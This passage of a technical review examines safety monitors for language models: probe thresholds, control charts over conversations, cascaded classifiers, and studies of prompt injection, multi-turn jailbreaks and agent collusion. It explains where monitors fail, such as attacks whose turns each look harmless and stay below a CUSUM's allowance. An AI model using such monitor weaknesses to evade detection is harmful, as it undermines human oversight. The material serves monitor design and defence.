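The first task was to recognise high-stakes requests, using the dataset from McKenzie and colleagues. The second was to predict whether Llama-3.2-3B would refuse a request. The third was to predict whether a Qwen2.5-7B agent would carry out planted instructions it had just read in AgentDojo, a test environment for prompt injection. The fourth was to predict whether an agent would fail at a web application task in ST-WebAgentBench.

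The alarm unit was a single request in the first two tasks and a case of ten attempts at the same task in AgentDojo. A case counted as a false alarm if at least one safe attempt scored above the threshold, and as a detection if at least one unsafe attempt did. A case with both kinds of attempt counted towards both rates. In the web test, the unit was a task template, which could cover several runs.

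| Task and monitor | AUROC | FPR at 5% budget | TPR at 5% budget | FPR at 10% budget | TPR at 10% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes requests, activations and text | 0.957 | 0.7% | 64.2% | 2.3% | 74.2% |
| Refusals, activations and text | 0.935 | 2.4% | 71.9% | 9.1% | 78.2% |
| AgentDojo, last token | 0.803 | 0% | 5.3% | 18.7% | 52.6% |
| AgentDojo, last token and text | 0.799 | 0% | 2.6% | 20.0% | 57.9% |
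| AgentDojo, mean over tokens | 0.922 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10.5% |
| Web tasks, last token | 0.874 | no threshold | no threshold | no threshold | no threshold |

No monitor reached the required 80%. The contrast between AUROC and detection was sharpest for the AgentDojo monitor that averaged activations over all tokens, which had an AUROC of 0.922 but caught none of the 38 unsafe cases at the 5% false-alarm budget. The monitor ranked individual attempts well, which is what its AUROC measures. But the alarm depends on the highest scores among ten attempts, and the highest-scoring safe attempts pushed the threshold above the scores of all the unsafe ones.

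Activations still helped in the first two tasks. At the 5% budget, adding them to a text-only monitor raised the TPR from 37.8% to 64.2% for high-stakes requests and from 61.3% to 71.9% for refusals. Some requests in the refusal test also appeared in the training data. On the 762 that did not, the combined monitor's TPR was 70.7% at the 5% budget and 77.4% at the 10% budget, so the overlap explains little of the result. In AgentDojo and the web test, activations brought no reliable gain over text.

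Gao notes several limits to these results. The first two analyses are retrospective, because earlier results on those benchmarks were known. AgentDojo had 38 unsafe cases instead of the planned 40, and the web test had 28 independent safe templates instead of 29. Both agent tests used one layer of one 7-billion-parameter model, with a single kind of attack in AgentDojo and a single application in the web test. The four tasks were not randomly selected, so their results cannot be used to estimate how often activation monitors fail in general. The study also did not measure the cost of reviewing or blocking cases.

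The AgentDojo figures also depend heavily on making ten attempts at each task. When Gao treated each attempt number as a separate test and recalibrated, the TPR of the monitor using the last token and text ranged from 0% to 95.7% at the 10% budget. The ten-attempt results therefore do not predict how the monitor would perform in a system that runs each task once.

### Three reasons a threshold fails

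Gao separates three causes of failure, each needing a different remedy. In the web test, the cause was too little calibration data. The test had only 23 independent safe templates, while a certified threshold needs 29 for a false-alarm budget of 10% and 59 for a budget of 5%. The monitor therefore raised no alarms. Reporting the resulting FPR of zero as a success would be a mistake, because the monitor was in effect switched off.

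Even when a small sample does give a threshold, that threshold can be so cautious that the monitor misses more unsafe requests than the budget requires. The high-stakes test had 69 safe calibration requests, so the threshold for a 5% budget had to be set at the highest of their scores, and the monitor's FPR was only 0.7%. If the scores of safe and unsafe requests were normally distributed with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.957 would correspond to a TPR of 49% at an FPR of 0.7% and 78% at an FPR of 5%. Much of the shortfall in that test probably came from the cautious threshold and would shrink with more data from new, independent requests.

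More calibration data cannot help where the scores of harmful and benign cases overlap. The refusal test had 372 calibration requests, enough to put the 5% threshold at the 12th highest score. Using an ordinary 5% quantile, with no guarantee, would have raised the activation monitor's TPR only from 71.9% to 74.8%. A later experiment set aside a larger share of the data for calibration, but that did not solve the problem either.

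Here the engineers need a better probe, or one trained for strict thresholds. Gao trained a probe to rank well only where the FPR is below 10%. The AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% budget the TPR rose from 77.8% to 81.1% and the FPR fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. This was an exploratory test, run after the original results were known. A separate version trained for the 5% budget had a lower TPR than the original probe, 57.4% compared with 71.9%.

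The third cause is a shift in the population, which pushed the FPR above the 10% budget in AgentDojo. Calibration on 100 safe cases had bounded the FPR at 8.9% with 95% confidence, but the last-token monitor flagged 14 of 75 safe test cases, or 18.7%. If both sets had come from the same population, the probability of a result that high would have been about 0.2%. The test cases involved different user tasks from the calibration cases, and the guarantee does not cover such a change.

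Bista and colleagues show that if the benign population changes by at most ε, measured as the largest change in the probability of any event, the average FPR of a conformal threshold is at most α + ε. A change of one percentage point is minor for a budget of 5%, but for a budget of 0.05% it could raise the FPR to 1.05%, 21 times the target. Such shifts therefore matter most for strict budgets, which are the ones that rare harms require. Updating the monitored model can also cause a shift, even if the traffic stays the same.

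Even when the average rate is low, one group of users can receive most of the false alarms. In AgentDojo, the text-only monitor had an FPR of 2.7% at the 5% budget, but both of its false alarms were on tasks involving the messaging service Slack, where the rate was 14.3%. An operator could set a separate threshold for each of the four groups of tasks. Keeping each group within a 5% budget at 95% confidence would require at least 59 independent safe cases per group, or 236 in all, but the calibration data had 100.

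## Following a conversation with control charts

A threshold on each turn misses a conversation in which every message is only slightly suspicious. Lowering the threshold flags too many benign conversations. If benign scores are normally distributed and independent across turns, a threshold one standard deviation above their average flags 16% of benign turns and 70% of seven-turn benign conversations. A control chart instead combines the scores of successive turns, so several weak signals can raise an alarm together.

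### Three charts

The operator first puts the scores on a common scale:

zₜ = (sₜ − μ₀) / σ₀

Here sₜ is the score of turn t, and μ₀ and σ₀ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores on benign turns. A value of 3 means the turn scored three standard deviations above the benign mean. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026) uses this scale for an activation probe that monitors groups of AI agents, then combines the scores over rounds of messages.

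A Shewhart chart raises an alarm when the latest score is too high:

zₜ > L, usually with L = 3

This is an ordinary threshold on each turn. An EWMA chart applies the limit to an exponentially weighted moving average, which is the same calculation as the EMA over tokens but with one value per turn:

mₜ = λzₜ + (1 − λ)mₜ₋₁, starting from m₀ = 0

alarm when mₜ > L √( (λ / (2 − λ)) × (1 − (1 − λ)²ᵗ) )

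The square root is the standard deviation of mₜ when benign scores are independent. A small λ gives older turns more influence.

A CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart adds up how far each score exceeds an allowance k, and never lets the total fall below zero:

Gₜ = max(0, Gₜ₋₁ + zₜ − k), starting from G₀ = 0

alarm when Gₜ ≥ h

On benign turns zₜ averages zero, so the allowance pulls the total back towards zero. Suppose a conversation has the standardised scores below, and the operator has set k = 0.5 and h = 4 for the CUSUM, and λ = 0.2 and L = 3 for the EWMA:

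| Turn | Score z | EWMA | EWMA limit | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.60 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 0.35 | 0.77 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 1.3 | 0.63 | 0.91 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 0.74 | 0.94 | 2.8 |
| 6 | 1.4 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 3.7 |
| 7 | 1.5 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 4.7 |

The CUSUM raises an alarm at the seventh turn, when it reaches 4.7. The EWMA narrowly crosses its limit at the same turn. The Shewhart chart raises no alarm because no single score reaches 3.

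The CUSUM also estimates when the trouble began, as the turn after the total was last at zero. In this example, that is the first turn. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (Alshaalan and Rodrigues, 2026) used the same rule inside a single prompt to find where an attacker had added text to a request. The score was the model's uncertainty about the next token, computed from its output probabilities. On Llama-2-7B, 79.6% of the chart's alarms fell inside the added text, compared with 17% to 46% for methods that score windows of tokens by how improbable they are.

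### Run length and delay

Engineers usually compare charts by two averages. The average run length is the number of turns before a chart raises a false alarm on benign traffic. The detection delay is the number of turns between a real change and the alarm. For independent, normally distributed scores whose mean rises by one standard deviation, standard calculations give:

| Chart | Average run length on benign turns | Average delay after the change |
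|---|---|---|
| Shewhart, L = 3 | 741 | 44 |
| CUSUM, k = 0.5, h = 4 | 336 | 8.4 |
| CUSUM, k = 0.5, h = 5 | 930 | 10.4 |

With a limit of 5, the CUSUM raises fewer false alarms than the Shewhart chart and detects the change in about a quarter of the time the Shewhart chart takes. The Shewhart chart is better for large, sudden changes, since a single score of 4 sets it off but adds only 3.5 to the CUSUM.

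The allowance of 0.5 follows from the size of the change. If harmful turns score δ standard deviations higher than benign ones on average, the logarithm of how much more likely a score is on a harmful turn than on a benign one is

log (p₁(z) / p₀(z)) = δ(z − δ/2)

With δ = 1 this is z − 0.5, so the CUSUM adds up evidence in the units of a statistical test. An operator who expects a smaller change should use a smaller allowance, and a higher limit to keep false alarms down.

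### What the optimality theorems assume

Page introduced the CUSUM in 1954, and Moustakides proved in 1986 that it has the shortest possible worst-case average delay for a given average run length. The proof assumes that scores are independent and follow one known distribution up to an unknown moment and another afterward. The stream also has to be long enough for averages over hundreds of observations to be meaningful.

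Conversations do not fit this model. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, points out that successive turns are dependent because users choose each prompt in response to what came before. Activations add further dependence because each one is computed from the whole conversation so far. Suppose a novelist asks one question about poison, and the scores of the following turns stay at 1.0 because the question is still in the language model's context. The CUSUM counts the same message again on each turn, gaining 0.5 each time, and reaches 4 after eight harmless turns.

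The subject of a conversation has a similar effect. Suppose differences between conversations account for half of the variance in benign scores. About 24% of benign conversations then have an average score above the allowance of 0.5, and the CUSUM will eventually raise an alarm on each of these if it continues. About 16% average more than 0.7, enough to reach a limit of 4 within roughly 20 turns. A security analyst who talks about malware all afternoon would be in this group.

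Most conversations are also too short for the theory. In four turns, the scores have to average at least 1.5 for the CUSUM to get from 0 to 4. Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, calculated how little even a long conversation can reveal. The study monitored whether a model's answers were correct, and used neither activations nor a safety score. If a monitor averages correctness over W turns, the smallest drop in accuracy it can reliably detect is

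δ = (z₁₋α σ₀ + z_β σ₁) / √W

where σ₀ and σ₁ are the standard deviations of a single right-or-wrong outcome before and after the drop, α is the false-alarm chance, β is the required chance of detection, and the two z values are the matching points of the normal distribution. Starting from 80% accuracy, with 20 turns, a 5% false-alarm chance and 80% detection, the drop has to be about 24 percentage points. If the monitor checks after each of 67 turns and splits the false-alarm chance between them, it has to be 38 points. An activation score can contain more information than a right-or-wrong answer, so these figures do not carry over directly, but the dependence on √W does.

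Benign conversations also drift, and not only the therapy-like and philosophical ones. The coding conversations that stayed in the normal range in Lu and colleagues' study lasted at most 15 turns, and longer ones may behave differently. *ContextEcho* (2026) compared models' answers after long agentic coding sessions with their answers after filler text, and found shifts in style and in how well the models followed simple format rules. A chart that correctly detects such a shift would still raise a false alarm, because nothing unsafe has happened.

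Drift also makes it hard to choose the baseline. Şenol gave three models 100-turn bookkeeping tasks. Their accuracy fell from about 60% in the first five turns to about 10% after turn 20, even when the questions stayed easy. If a chart's baseline had come from the opening of each conversation, much of the decline would have counted as normal. Taking the baseline from other people's conversations avoids this, but then the subject of the conversation affects the score again.

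### False alarms per conversation

For conversations that last 20 turns, the chance that a benign conversation raises an alarm at any point is more useful than an average run length of 336 turns. If scores are independent, that run length corresponds to a chance of roughly 6% over 20 turns, or slightly less because the chart starts from zero. If scores are dependent, the chance can't be calculated from the average run length alone.

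As with an agent's tasks, the operator can take the highest value that G reaches in each of a sample of benign conversations and set h from these values, using the certified order statistic if the sample is large enough. The turns within a conversation may then depend on each other in any way, as long as the conversations are independent. The conversations should also be of similar length, because G has more chances to reach a high value in a longer one.

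*Valid Early Detection of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) proves a guarantee of this kind for monitors that check an image generator at every step. It also covers a simpler method, which divides the allowed false-alarm rate by the number of checks. This method keeps the overall rate within the limit, but its threshold is stricter than necessary when the turns of a conversation are alike.

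*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) shows that a threshold set using the wrong data can fail badly. Its detectors accumulate risk over a conversation and were tested on ordinary chats from ShareGPT, a public collection. One detector flagged all 120 chats in an early sample when its threshold was set using one attack dataset, but none of about 1,000 chats when it was set using another. A second detector flagged 11.6% or 20.0% of chats, depending on which version of the second dataset was used to set its threshold.

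Another construction limits the chance of a false alarm for conversations of any length. It multiplies the likelihood ratios together instead of adding their logarithms with a floor at zero:

Mₜ = Mₜ₋₁ × p₁(zₜ) / p₀(zₜ), starting from M₀ = 1

In a benign conversation the expected value of M stays at 1. By Ville's inequality, M then has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, just as a gambler who starts a fair game with one coin has at most a 5% chance of ever holding 20. In general, an alarm threshold of 1/α keeps the chance of a false alarm at or below α. In the worked example, with δ = 1, M is 16.4 at turn 5 and 40.4 at turn 6, so this test raises its alarm at turn 6, one turn before the CUSUM.

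The floor at zero is the main difference between the two methods. Twenty ordinary turns lower the logarithm of M by about 10 on average, and the scores from a later attack must first offset that drop. The CUSUM reacts faster to a late attack because its floor prevents such a deficit from building up, but its chance of a false alarm grows as the conversation gets longer. The guarantee for M also requires the correct benign distribution for each score given the earlier ones. Schirmer and colleagues describe this construction as the basis of the e-valuators, which estimate the likelihood ratios from data.

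*CURA* (2026) compares the two approaches on agents that operate a computer, where the aim is to predict failed tasks instead of harm. Its step scores come from several models fitted to successful runs, including one that predicts the screen. Over 200 random splits of the successful runs, the CUSUM gave these averages on runs held out for testing:

| False-alarm budget | Successful runs flagged | Failed runs caught |
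|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.9% | 24% |
| 10% | 5.6% | 41% |
| 20% | 14.0% | 56% |

A variant whose guarantee holds for runs of any length flagged 9.7% of successful runs at the 10% budget. It raised alarms earlier than the CUSUM but caught fewer failures.

### Tests on attacks spread over several turns

*SafeDream* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the most favourable result for a chart built on activations. Before each reply, its system takes the activation at layer 19 of Qwen2.5-7B and projects it onto five directions from the refusal cone that Wollschläger and colleagues found. A small network converts these projections, together with 64 features learned from the same activation, into a risk between 0 and 1. A CUSUM then accumulates the log-odds of that risk, minus their benign average.

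When the CUSUM is high but still below the limit, a second small network predicts how the activation features would change over three more turns. It runs eight simulations with user messages drawn from attacks and eight with benign messages. If the CUSUM rises much higher in the attack simulations than in the benign ones, the system raises the alarm early.

Yan and colleagues measured the lead, which is the number of turns between the alarm and the first harmful answer. An answer counted as harmful if at least two of three separate classifiers flagged it. GPT-4o wrote the benign conversations, which covered the same topics as the attacks.

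| Test set | AUROC | Benign conversations flagged | Average lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGuard-Train | 0.908 | 7.9% | 1.11 turns |
| SafeDialBench | 0.912 | 6.6% | 1.20 turns |
| SafeMTData | 0.915 | 8.0% | 1.06 turns |

Five text classifiers that judged each turn separately did worse on XGuard-Train. On average they raised the alarm after the harmful answer, and they flagged 14.7% to 22.4% of benign conversations at their default thresholds.

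The lead depends heavily on what counts as harmful. If one classifier's vote is enough to count an answer as harmful, SafeDream's alarm on XGuard-Train moves from an average of 1.11 turns before the first harmful answer to 1.53 turns after it. The false-positive rate is also high for a deployed service. With that rate and the 88.7% detection rate on this test set, only about 1% of alarms would be correct if one conversation in 1,000 were an attack.

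Removing parts of the system shows what the CUSUM contributes:

| Version, on XGuard-Train | Attacks caught | Benign conversations flagged | Average lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 88.7% | 7.9% | 1.11 |
| Without the CUSUM | 93.8% | 13.8% | 1.49 |
| Without simulated turns | 75.4% | 10.2% | 0.53 |
| With simulated attacks only | 86.2% | 25.6% | 1.01 |

The system caught more attacks, and caught them sooner, without the CUSUM, even though the usual reason for a CUSUM is to catch attacks that checks on single turns miss. The CUSUM reduced false alarms, but a higher threshold on the version without it would have done so too, and Yan and colleagues do not compare the versions at the same false-positive rate. The versions also seem to differ in other ways. Simulated turns can only add alarms, yet removing them raised the false-positive rate, so the retrained network or its threshold must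 have changed too.

There is better evidence that the order of turns matters. When Yan and colleagues shuffled the turns, the AUROC fell from 0.908 to 0.633. But all their experiments used one monitored model, and they warn that unfamiliar kinds of attack may require retraining.

Corll (2026), in *Amplify, Don't Create*, examined the CUSUM more directly in a study of prompt injection that used scores from text. Each event in an agent's run, such as a user message or a tool output, received the higher of the scores from two fixed text classifiers. Corll compared the highest single score in a run with the highest value of a CUSUM whose allowance was the median benign score.

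On nine attacks and 40 benign runs, the AUROC was 0.828 using each run's highest score and 0.858 using the CUSUM. This difference could be due to chance (95% interval from −0.033 to 0.100). Each attack contained at least one conspicuous event, so accumulating scores added little.

Corll then built slower attacks by planting four instructions in each run, each scoring below the alarm threshold of 0.50, and made four harmless insertions in other runs. On tasks with code repositories, the planted instructions raised the CUSUM more than the harmless insertions did in 17 of 24 comparisons, an AUROC of 0.708. The rise in the highest single score did not distinguish the two groups (AUROC 0.417). These four attacks and six benign runs show that accumulating scores can work, but they are too few to estimate how often.

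On a broader set of tasks, the CUSUM's AUROC was 0.167. The text classifiers gave about 0.42 to nearly every action, harmful or not, and the allowance was 0.43. An instruction that scores 0.48 adds 0.05 to the total, but any number of instructions that score 0.42 add nothing. Corll tried allowances from 0.25 to 0.50 and found none that worked. A chart can therefore only amplify differences, even small ones, that already exist between the scores of harmful and benign turns. In this study, the useful scores lay in a narrow band between about 0.45 and 0.50.

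In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) found the same weakness on a larger scale. They ran 6,000 four-turn conversations against six open models and monitored them with a CUSUM on text scores. A keyword scorer scored half of the conversations and a language model scored the other half. The monitor caught 306 of the 2,526 successful jailbreaks (12.11%). It raised alarms slightly more often in conversations without a successful jailbreak, in 523 of 3,474 (15.1%).

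Pratap and colleagues attribute the result to a lack of drift in the scores. The CUSUM's guarantee requires scores to average above the allowance once an attack begins, but each message in these attacks looked harmless, and the scores stayed in the benign range. Alarm rates also bore little relation to how often the attacks succeeded. Against DeepSeek-R1, 75.7% of attacks succeeded and 12.7% of conversations had alarms, while against Gemma 4, 21.0% succeeded and 26.8% had alarms.

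The conversations without a jailbreak seem to have been failed attacks, and an alarm on a failed attack is not a mistake, so the 15.1% is probably not a false-positive rate in the usual sense. The low detection rate is harder to dismiss, although it applies to the researchers' own version of the monitor. The published design they tested does not specify how to accumulate scores, and its developers reported 93% success on a different set of attacks. Pratap and colleagues also did not report results for the two scorers separately.

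The gap between 88.7% and 12.11% does not show that activations are better than text, because the two studies used different attacks and models, and SafeDream was trained on conversations from the same collections it was tested on. Running the same chart on both kinds of score over the same conversations would settle the question, but neither study did this.

A probe trained on single requests could also give falling scores during some multi-turn attacks, and a CUSUM of those scores would then return to zero. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) found that, under one published attack, the activations for the harmful answer were closer to benign examples than to harmful ones by the end of the conversation.

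Operators can have the detector score the whole history at every turn instead of using a chart. *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) compares this with scoring each user message alone, raising an alarm if any turn crosses the threshold. Including the earlier user messages reduced false alarms from 51.2% to 22.0% of benign conversations, and misses from 6.3% to 4.2% of harmful ones. Activations already reflect the history, so operators should check whether a chart improves on the latest score before adding one.

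Some attacks may produce no gradual change to detect. *ADVERSA* (2026) tested current frontier models under sustained pressure and, unlike Salmani and Lewis, found no sign that the models' resistance steadily weakened. In conversations without a successful jailbreak, answers varied in the early rounds and then settled into refusal. These conversations are the least likely to show weakening, however, because the model held out.

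### Directions that track the model's own behaviour

The scores described so far mostly measure what the user is trying to do. A monitor can also track changes in the model's behavior, using activation directions that represent its character.

The Assistant Axis of Lu and colleagues is one such direction. They had each of three models play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and answer the same 240 questions in each role. They averaged the activations over the tokens of each answer, then over all answers in which the model fully adopted the role. The axis is

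v = (average activation as the default assistant) − (average over the roles)

To follow a conversation, Lu and colleagues average the activations over each model answer and project the result onto v. In one simulated conversation with a user in emotional distress, the projection for Llama 3.3 70B fell over many turns, and the model eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts. For a control chart, the operator would reverse the sign so a low projection gives a high score.

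The projection predicted later harm only moderately well (r = 0.39 to 0.52) in a test that followed each of 2,750 role-play openings with 440 harmful requests. One reason is that the axis measures distance from the assistant, not the kind of character the model has adopted. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gives more harmful answers. Projections close to the assistant end of the axis very rarely preceded harm, so the axis may be more useful for ruling out danger than for identifying it.

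A CUSUM also probably does not suit this score. The text of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the next projection, but only 10% of the variation in its change from the previous turn. If the projection depends mostly on the latest message, a CUSUM will largely measure how long the user has stayed on an emotional or philosophical subject.

Lu and colleagues did not test the axis as an alarm, so they report no false-positive or true-positive rates. Their method uses a threshold to decide when to intervene, pushing the activation back up when its projection falls below that value. The threshold is near the average for normal assistant answers, so using it as an alarm limit would flag a large share of ordinary turns, perhaps half.

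Persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, do the same for single traits such as sycophancy. Given a written description of the trait, an automated procedure collects answers that show it and answers that do not. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the vector is again a difference of means and that developers can use it to monitor or suppress the trait. *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026) also describes persona vectors as a way to monitor shifts during deployment.

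*Neural Transparency* (2025) tested how closely such scores follow a trait whose strength is known. A language model wrote five system prompts for each of five levels of each trait. The level explained 73% to 90% of the variation in scores for toxicity, empathy and three other traits, 56% to 57% for sycophancy and encouragement, and 34% for hallucination. This shows that the vectors respond to instructions about a trait, but the experiment did not test whether a rising score during a conversation predicts what the model will do next.

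Instructions can mislead a monitor. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* studied probes for secret cooperation between agents and found that even the strongest probe trained on agents told to collude mostly detected the instruction to collude, although its training data included hard negatives. A persona monitor could have the same fault and mistake a user's request for a villain's voice in a story for a change in the model's own conduct.

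One drift detector, *Nautilus Compass* (2026), has been used in production, but it works on text. It compares the meaning of incoming prompts with sets of good and bad examples. Many of its false alarms came from automatic notices that the agent's software inserted into the conversation, because their technical vocabulary resembled the bad examples. Skipping these notices cut false alarms by an estimated 80% in the developers' own sessions. An activation monitor for agents would need a similar rule about which turns to chart, since a CUSUM would add up the scores of repeated notices just as it would those of an attack.

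## What happens after an alarm

When a score crosses the threshold, the operator can block the request, pass it to a weaker model, run a second classifier, log the case for later analysis or send it to a human reviewer. The choice determines how many false alarms the operator can tolerate, because blocking a benign request harms the user much more than briefly delaying the answer.

### What a mistake costs

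Suppose that preventing one harmful answer is worth B and that each false alarm costs C, in the same units. If a share π of requests is harmful, a response does more good than damage only while

FPR < (π × TPR × B) / ((1 − π) × C)

The table applies this to an invented service in which 100 requests in a million are harmful, the monitor catches 90% of them, and preventing a harmful answer is worth 1,000 units:

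| Response | Cost of a false alarm | Break-even FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Block the request | 20 | 0.45% |
| Send it to a weaker model | 2 | 4.5% |
| Run a second classifier | 0.1 | 90% |

At the break-even rate, the response's benefits and harms cancel out, so the operator should stay well below it. A single alarm is worth acting on only if its chance of being true exceeds C / (B + C), which is about 2% for blocking and 0.2% for using the weaker model. One probe can therefore have several thresholds, with a mild response at a low score and a severe one at a high score.

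The value of B also depends on the response. Handing a request to a weaker model prevents less harm than blocking it, because the weaker model may still give an attacker some help. Logging prevents no harm at the time, but it lets the operator find people who keep trying and close their accounts. Users also lose some privacy, because the operator has to keep their conversations.

### Cascades

A cascade screens all traffic with a monitor that uses little compute and sends only suspicious cases to a classifier that uses more. Users don't notice most of the monitor's false alarms, because the classifier clears them. The monitor can therefore have a threshold that would be far too low if it blocked requests itself. However, harmful requests that the monitor misses never reach the classifier. If the monitor passes on 95% of harmful requests and the classifier catches 90% of those, the cascade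 catches 85.5%.

In the Gemini study, Kramár and colleagues used two thresholds, t₀ and t₁, on the probe's score s:

- if s ≤ t₀, allow the request;
- if t₀ < s < t₁, let a language model decide;
- if s ≥ t₁, treat the request as an attack.

With t₀ = −2 and t₁ = 5, for example, the system would allow a request that scores −3, send one that scores 1 to the language model, and flag one that scores 6 without using the language model. Raising t₁ lets the language model correct more of the probe's false alarms, and lowering t₀ lets it catch more of the probe's misses, but both changes require more computation.

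Kramár and colleagues set the two thresholds separately, rather than using the simpler method of placing them at equal distances on either side of the probe's ordinary threshold. Their weighted error counts false positives on ordinary traffic far more heavily than misses, so the best band need not be symmetrical. They tried all pairs of thresholds and recorded how much computation each pair used and its weighted error.

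There are only finitely many pairs, so an operator's budget may fall between two of them. The operator can then choose between those two at random for each request. If one pair uses 2 units per request with an error of 2.2% and another uses 8 units with an error of 1.9%, using each for half of the requests takes 5 units per request on average, with an error of 2.05%.

On the cyberattack test sets, the selected probe alone had a weighted error of 2.64%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify every request, had 2.04%. A cascade that sent about 8% of requests to Flash had a lower error than either. According to the study, a cascade can also beat Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of its cost. If all requests cost the same to classify, that cascade could send only about 2% of them to Flash, so the two results probably come from different threshold settings.

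Sending more requests to Flash eventually made the cascade worse, because Flash overturned correct decisions by the probe. As a second stage, Flash gave a lower error than the more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro at every level of cost, even though the calculation ignored the text that Pro generates while reasoning. The error bars are wide, and most overlap. Kramár and colleagues also used the test results to choose how many requests to defer, which makes the cascade look slightly better than it is. The study is stronger evidence for using a cascade than for any particular pair of thresholds.

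### The cascade on Claude

The system that Cunningham and colleagues built for Claude Sonnet 4.5 differs in two ways. It has no upper threshold, so the probe can never block an exchange by itself. And when the probe escalates an exchange to the second classifier, a version of Claude Haiku 4.5 fine-tuned for the task, its own score still counts in the final decision:

z = 0.55 × z(probe) + 0.45 × z(classifier)

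Suppose the system flags an exchange when z is above zero. If the probe's score is 3 and the classifier's is −3, z is 0.30 and the system flags the exchange. If the classifier's score is −4 instead, z is −0.15 and the exchange continues. To prevent a flag, the classifier's negative score has to be somewhat larger in magnitude than the probe's positive score.

Anthropic ran the system on live Sonnet 4.5 traffic from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026 as a shadow deployment, scoring exchanges without acting on them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the full system flagged 0.05%. Blocking every exchange the probe escalated would therefore have interrupted about 110 times as many exchanges as blocking only those the full system flagged.

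The 0.05% includes any harmful exchanges the system flagged correctly, so the false-positive rate is at most about 0.05%. The figure doesn't measure how many harmful exchanges the system missed.

Cunningham and colleagues compare four systems:

| System | Compute, relative to the last generation | Production queries refused |
|---|---|---|
| Last generation: separate classifiers for prompt and answer | 100% | 0.073% |
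| One text classifier that judges the answer with its prompt | 150% | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Cascade of a probe and a text classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% |

Replacing the small text classifier with a probe cut compute by a factor of about eight. The small classifier took about a third as much compute to run as the large one, and it sent about 10% of traffic onward. If running the large classifier on all traffic takes 1 unit of compute, that cascade takes 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units, 77% of which goes to the small classifier. A probe uses almost no compute, and only 5.5% of traffic reaches the large classifier in the new cascade, so the total is about 0.055 units, or about an eighth as much.

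The reduction in refusals is less clear. Cunningham and colleagues contrast the 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% that Anthropic reported for its first system, but in their own comparison the previous generation refused only 0.073%. The cascade without a probe refused even fewer queries than the one with it, though the gap of 0.014 percentage points may have nothing to do with the probe, because the systems guarded different Claude models. These figures show that the probe made the system cheaper to run, but not that it reduced false alarms. In a separate comparison, the probe alone flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the text classifiers did.

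### What activations add to text

Since activations contain nothing about a request that the full text lacks, a perfect text classifier would gain nothing from them. Real text classifiers make mistakes, and a probe can help if it makes different ones. The results on Gemini show how different they can be:

| Test data | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |
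| Harmless security questions flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Harmless multi-turn security conversations flagged | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| Short attacks missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Multi-turn attacks missed | 26.3% | 13.5% |

Flash was better at following an attack over several turns, while the probe raised fewer false alarms on legitimate security work. Part of this difference comes from the monitors' thresholds. Kramár and colleagues tuned the probe's threshold using their weighted error, but they could not adjust Flash's yes-or-no output.

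A second monitor helps more when its errors are less correlated with the first one's. Suppose two monitors each separate harmful from benign requests by three standard deviations, with normally distributed noise. At a 1% false-positive rate, either one alone catches 75% of harmful requests. Averaging their scores raises this to 77% if the noise in the two scores has a correlation of 0.9, and to 87% if the correlation is 0.5.

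This probably explains why, on recorded jailbreaks against Claude, adding a probe to the Haiku-based classifier helped much more than adding a second text classifier. Cunningham and colleagues chose the best weighting for each pair on the same attacks they used for testing. But equal weights worked nearly as well for the probe and the Haiku-based classifier, so the choice of weighting can't account for much of the gain.

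Karne's finding that no pair of monitors beat the best single one does not necessarily contradict this, because in that study either monitor could raise the alarm, so the pair produced the false alarms of both. With an average, a low score from one monitor can cancel a mistaken high score from the other. The benefit is still not universal, as Gao's two agent tests showed.

Guan and colleagues compared probes and text classifiers on the same answers from Qwen2.5-32B. One text classifier was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that they fine-tuned on the probes' training data. The other was Qwen3Guard-Stream, which its developers built to check answers as they appear. The last three columns describe monitoring while the model was still writing:

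| Monitor | AUROC on finished answers | Harmful answers caught | Safe answers flagged | Median point of first alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe with rolling means | 0.971 | 91.3% | 1.7% | 14% of the way through |
| Fine-tuned Qwen, 7B | 0.995 | 57.5% | 16.3% | 16% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, 4B | 0.996 | 94.8% | 5.8% | 3% |

Both text classifiers ranked finished answers better than the probe did. While answers were still being written, however, the fine-tuned classifier had much higher false-positive and false-negative rates than the probe, so a high AUROC on finished answers is a poor guide to how a monitor handles an unfinished one. Qwen3Guard caught slightly more unsafe answers than the probe, and sooner, but it flagged over three times as many safe ones. Without results at the same false-positive rate, it is unclear whether Qwen3Guard or the probe is better.

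Qwen3Guard needed about 760,000 times as many additional operations as a probe that reuses the monitored model's activations.

Running a good text classifier on all traffic is usually more accurate than using a probe. If that is too expensive, an operator may get most of the classifier's accuracy by running it only on the few per cent of traffic that a probe selects, and may detect somewhat more unsafe requests by combining the two scores.

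### Blocking an answer or rewriting it

Guan and colleagues tested three ways to handle a draft answer that sets off an alarm: replacing it with a refusal, asking the model to rewrite it safely, and generating it again while pushing the model's activations more strongly towards safe behaviour.

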